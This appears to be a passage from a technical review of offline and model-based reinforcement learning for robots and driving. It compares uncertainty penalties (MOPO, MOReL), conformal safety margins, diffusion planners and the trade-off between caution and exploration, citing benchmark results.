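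Copying a good driver's usual behaviour can be dangerous on ice. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car that brakes at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared stops in 32 metres. On ice that allows only 1 metre per second squared, it needs 96 metres. The lidar map in Rhinehart and colleagues' system contains no measure of grip, so a plan to stop in 32 metres can score as well on ice as on a dry road. An ensemble may not help, because all its members receive the same map.

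Demonstrations can miss a rare danger even when the demonstrators are competent and the scene is familiar. Suppose drivers habitually pass very close to a row of parked cars, and a door opens into their path in 0.3 per cent of drives. The chance that a thousand recorded drives include no such event is about 5 per cent. An imitative model trained on such a set would learn that passing close is normal, without any example of the danger.

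Ordinary tests can miss gaps in coverage too. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) warns that a low error on held-out recordings is necessary but not sufficient for good driving.

### Staying where the model is reliable

In *offline reinforcement learning*, an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot act in the real environment during training. Two such methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, train a policy inside a learned dynamics model. They limit the agent to situations where the model seems reliable, instead of those where the demonstrator went.

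*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a hard cut-off. It trains four dynamics models and, like MOPP, sets a threshold on their disagreement. If their disagreement about a state-action pair exceeds the threshold, MOReL treats the pair as unknown. Unknown pairs lead to an artificial state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and which gives a large negative reward at every step.

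MOPO, from Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, uses a penalty instead:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where u estimates the model's error and λ sets the size of the penalty. The agent can therefore take a few uncertain steps if the reward is high enough. Suppose a familiar route earns 1 at each of ten steps, and a shortcut earns 2 at each of ten steps but has two uncertain ones with u = 1.5. With λ = 2, MOPO values the shortcut at 20 − 6 = 14 and takes it. Under MOReL, the shortcut ends in HALT at the first uncertain step if the models disagree too much there.

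If u is an upper bound on the model's error and λ is large enough, the penalised return never exceeds the true return. Yu and colleagues also prove that the learned policy's true return is then at least that of any other policy π minus 2λ times π's total uncertainty. An unfamiliar policy can therefore be worth learning if its extra reward exceeds this amount.

In practice, nobody has such a bound, so MOPO uses the largest spread that any model in its ensemble predicts for the next state. This spread includes randomness in the environment, which means MOPO also penalises situations with random outcomes, even when the models predict the distribution of those outcomes accurately. MOReL instead measures how much its models disagree, which should be low in those situations.

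Later work uses both ideas. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies MOPO's penalty to policies for real robots. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends imagined trajectories at unknown actions, as MOReL does, but gives zero reward afterwards. This discourages the agent from taking those actions only if it could expect to earn more than zero by continuing.

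To test whether MOPO could go beyond its data, Yu and colleagues recorded a simulated cheetah and a four-legged "ant" as they learned to run forwards. They then replaced the rewards so that the cheetah had to jump while running and the ant had to run at a 30-degree angle. The table compares returns on these new tasks.

| Task | Best recorded attempt | Best of three methods that stay near the recorded policy | Learned model without a penalty | MOPO |
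|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, jumping | 1,809 | 1,070 | 2,971 | 4,017 |
| Ant, running at an angle | 2,312 | 2,333 | 14 | 2,531 |

On the jumping task, staying near the recorded policy gave almost three quarters less return than MOPO. On the ant's task it gave only 8 per cent less, probably because running at an angle is much closer to running forwards than jumping is. MOPO's penalty was also essential for the ant, since the same kind of learning without it achieved almost no return.

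### What poor recordings change

If the recordings come from a poor controller, a method that copies it will usually be poor too. A method that relies on the dynamics model can do better, because clumsy movements still show how the robot responds to its controls. Kidambi and colleagues tested MOReL on recordings from partly trained controllers and on the same amount of data from random ones.

| Robot | Approximate return of the partly trained controller | MOReL, data from that controller | MOReL, random data |
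|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper | 1,000 | 3,642 | 2,354 |
| Half-Cheetah | 4,000 | 6,028 | 2,698 |
| Two-legged walker | 1,000 | 3,709 | 1,290 |
| Four-legged ant | 1,000 | 3,663 | 1,001 |

MOReL improved on the partly trained controller every time, and by more than a factor of three for three of the robots. It did much worse with random data, because random movements rarely reach the states that a good gait passes through.

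No offline method can fully avoid this dependence on the data. Kidambi and colleagues prove that if the best policy spends even a small share of its time on unrecorded states and actions, there are tasks in which every offline method earns a lower return than that policy. If that share is 0.2 per cent, the discount factor is 0.99 and the largest possible return is 100, the unavoidable loss is at least about 1.1.

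Whether behaviour cloning outperforms model-based methods can depend on the quality of the recordings. On random data from the hopper, behaviour cloning scored 1.6, MOPO 11.7 and MOReL 53.6, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. When half the data came from a fully trained controller, cloning scored 111.9, MOPO 23.7 and MOReL 108.7. On that data, MOPO also did worse than the same kind of method without a penalty, which averaged 56.0. MOReL's result shows that relying on a model doesn't have to lower the score this much on good data, but the two methods differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to MOReL's hard cut-off.

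### Leaving the data with a safety margin

Sometimes an agent has to cross unfamiliar ground to reach its goal. Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, let a robot do this but make it keep further from obstacles when its model may be wrong. The method works in four steps:

1. One network learns the dynamics, and another learns how large the first network's errors tend to be, and in which directions.
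2. A weighted form of conformal prediction compares these estimates with errors on held-out recordings. Recordings close to the planned state and action count most. The method then scales the estimates up until they cover the required share of errors.
3. The planner calculates how errors of this size could add up despite the robot's steering corrections. This gives a tube around the plan, and the whole tube must avoid the obstacles.
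4. The robot executes one action, adds the observed error to the held-out set and plans again.

Step 2 reserves some weight for the unknown error at the planned point and treats that error as infinite. If 3,000 recordings each have a weight of 0.5 and the unknown error has a weight of 1, the unknown error makes up 0.07 per cent of the total weight. If the recordings are so far from the planned point that each has a weight of 0.01, its share rises to 3.2 per cent. The experiments allowed the bound to miss only about 0.67 per cent of errors at each step, which is less than 3.2 per cent, so no finite bound would be possible in the second case.

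Over a 15-step plan, these allowances add up to a 10 per cent chance of failure. Each replanning adds another 0.67 percentage points, so the guaranteed chance of safety is only 33 per cent after 100 rounds and zero after 150. The real chance may be much higher. The guarantee also needs an allowance for unfamiliarity, which Srinivasan and colleagues calculate by assuming that the model's errors change gradually from one place to the next. A patch of ice with a sharp edge would break this assumption.

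A simulated car had to drive from one strip of ground to another. Its training data came only from those two strips, and steering and acceleration behaved differently in between. The new method succeeded in all ten runs and an ordinary planner in eight. The new method's average prediction error was almost the same, but its average closest distance to the obstacle was 1.46 metres instead of 1.32. With a simulated quadcopter, the new method succeeded in eight of ten runs and the ordinary planner in four. Ten runs are too few to establish either difference in success rate. The new method took two to four times as long to plan.

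In another test, the car started outside its training data, and the errors at first exceeded the method's bounds. They fell within the bounds only after the car had collected new data, so the protection was weakest at the start.

### New combinations of familiar movements

A diffusion planner can also reach unfamiliar plans by combining familiar pieces. *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* (Jeon, Min and Park, 2025) argues that guidance often leaves such planners stuck on plans like those in their data, even when a better one exists. Its planner first generates a varied set of "parent" plans by pushing them apart during denoising. It then picks a random point on each parent, keeps the plan up to that point, adds some noise to the rest and denoises it again with guidance towards the reward. The pretrained network shapes each new branch, which helps keep the movements feasible.

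In one test, the tree-guided planner had learned to travel between two points in a maze and now had to collect a piece of gold away from the usual path as well. It scored 43.7 on average, compared with 21.1 for sampling many plans and keeping the best. In another test, a robot arm had to stack blocks where the reward was highest, but the reward had a broad peak at a mediocre location and a narrow, higher peak elsewhere. The tree-guided planner scored 66.8, while the best earlier method scored 39.7 and tended to stack everything at the mediocre location.

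Jeon and colleagues' ablations suggest that the branches matter more than the force that pushes the parents apart, although the researchers credit the wide exploration this force produces. Removing the branches lowered the score from 43.7 to 24.7 in the maze and from 66.8 to 35.5 with the blocks, while removing that force lowered it to 40.1 and 66.6.

The method requires a reward that can score new plans at test time and extra computation to generate and compare them. It also relies on that reward being accurate, because wider exploration finds more plans that the reward overrates.

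Better search can help even when a planner doesn't test whether predicted states are familiar. In *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models*, Gao, Yang and Kingston (2026) build a tree of predicted states and deliberately extend its less explored branches. A real robot that had to move around a block before pushing it succeeded in nine of ten attempts with this method, and in five of ten with standard sampling methods. The planner does not check where its model is reliable and depends on frequent replanning to correct errors.

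### Familiar states on unfamiliar routes

Recordings can cover nearly every state but only a few of the possible trajectories. For example, a square grid of streets with ten junctions on each side has 48,620 shortest routes between opposite corners, and ten of them can together cover all 100 junctions. An imitative model trained on those ten might give the other routes a low density, even though every junction on them appears in the training data.

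*Trajectory Planning without Trajectory Data* (Yong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that many planning failures have this cause. Its method, Ariadne, trains a diffusion model on individual states, without any record of their order. The model estimates the density of states, and the directions in which this density falls steeply lead away from the valid ones.

Ariadne builds a path by taking small steps along a straight line to the goal and removing the part of each step that points away from the valid states. This alone can leave the path far from its goal, so the method gradually adds a correction. In a small test where the valid states formed a semicircle, the uncorrected path was on average 0.03 from the semicircle but ended 3.37 from the goal. With the correction, the average distance from the semicircle rose to 0.08, but the path ended 0.40 from the goal.

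| Task | Trajectory planner without routes to the test goals | Ariadne | Trajectory planner with full data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 52.7 | 55.7 | 120.5 |
| Large maze | 42.0 | 50.6 | 120.4 |
| Two robot arms, average success | not tested | 53.3% | 31.7% |

In the mazes, Ariadne did slightly better than Diffuser, the trajectory planner, when neither had a route to the goal in its training data, but training on full trajectories improved results by far more than Ariadne's advantage. Ariadne did better with the robot arms, perhaps because the recordings used to train Diffuser there came from a classical planner whose routes were not particularly short.

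Ariadne assumes that a system can move between any two valid states that are close together. The positions beside and inside a parking space are both valid and only a couple of metres apart, but a car cannot slide sideways from one to the other. Yong and colleagues acknowledge this problem, especially for movements that cannot be undone, and suggest modelling transitions instead of single states.

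### The cost of staying close

Researchers disagree about how much performance to give up for predictability. Those who favour caution penalise or forbid unfamiliar behaviour and accept that the agent will miss some good plans. Others argue that an agent limited to recorded behaviour cannot improve on poor demonstrations or do tasks that nobody has demonstrated.

Ni and colleagues illustrate the second view with a two-armed slot machine. The recordings show one arm, which pays out half the time, and contain nothing about the other. An agent with a large enough penalty for uncertainty always pulls the familiar arm and wins about 50 times in 100 pulls. Another agent tries the unknown arm ten times and then uses the better arm for the remaining 90 pulls. If the unknown arm pays out 90 per cent of the time, this agent wins about 90 times, 40 more than the first agent. If it pays out only 10 per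 cent of the time, the agent wins about 46 times, four fewer than the first.

The example works only if a bad pull does little harm. If one pull of the unknown arm could wreck the car, ten trials would be far too many.

To apply the idea to robots, Ni and colleagues trained 100 dynamics models and a policy that adapts during a task by remembering what has happened so far. They stopped an imagined trajectory when uncertainty exceeded the highest level in the recordings, so their method limits how far training relies on the models even though it does not penalise uncertainty.

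| Tasks | Datasets | Ni and colleagues | Best cautious method with a dynamics model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| Walking and running, narrower data | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Handling objects | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

The cautious methods had higher averages in all four groups, although the best one differed by group. The results also depended on the data. Ni's method was among the best on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 medium-quality ones with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 with narrow coverage.

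Adding a penalty to Ni's own method gives a cleaner comparison. On the 12 ordinary walking and running datasets, the average score stayed near 80 with mild penalties but fell to 57.4 with the strongest. On one hopper dataset, however, a penalty nearly doubled the score, from 54.2 to 105.8.

Kidambi and colleagues found evidence that caution makes a policy's performance more predictable. The return that MOReL predicted in its pessimistic model never greatly exceeded the real return. Without that pessimism, policies often improved at first and then got worse after a few hundred rounds of training. An engineer who cannot test a policy safely would have good reason to prefer one trained with pessimism, even if policies trained without it sometimes scored higher.

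*DriveZero* provides some of the strongest evidence for going beyond demonstrations. Its driving policy started with random behaviour and learned in simulation from written rewards for safety, compliance and comfort. It scored an average of 93.6 on the nuPlan driving benchmark and beat a replay of the human driver's recorded path on all three test sets. But a replay cannot respond when other vehicles depart from the recording, so it is a weak stand-in for a human driver in the tests with reactive traffic. The policy also still depended on human recordings for its training scenes and destinations.

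In driving, a simulator can let an agent fail safely. Without one, an agent can retrain its model on its own attempts if it can make them safely, or ask for help if an expert knows what to do. Even the offline comparisons relied partly on trials in the true environment. Ni and colleagues chose some of their settings for each dataset by testing finished policies there, and say that the methods they compared with did the same.
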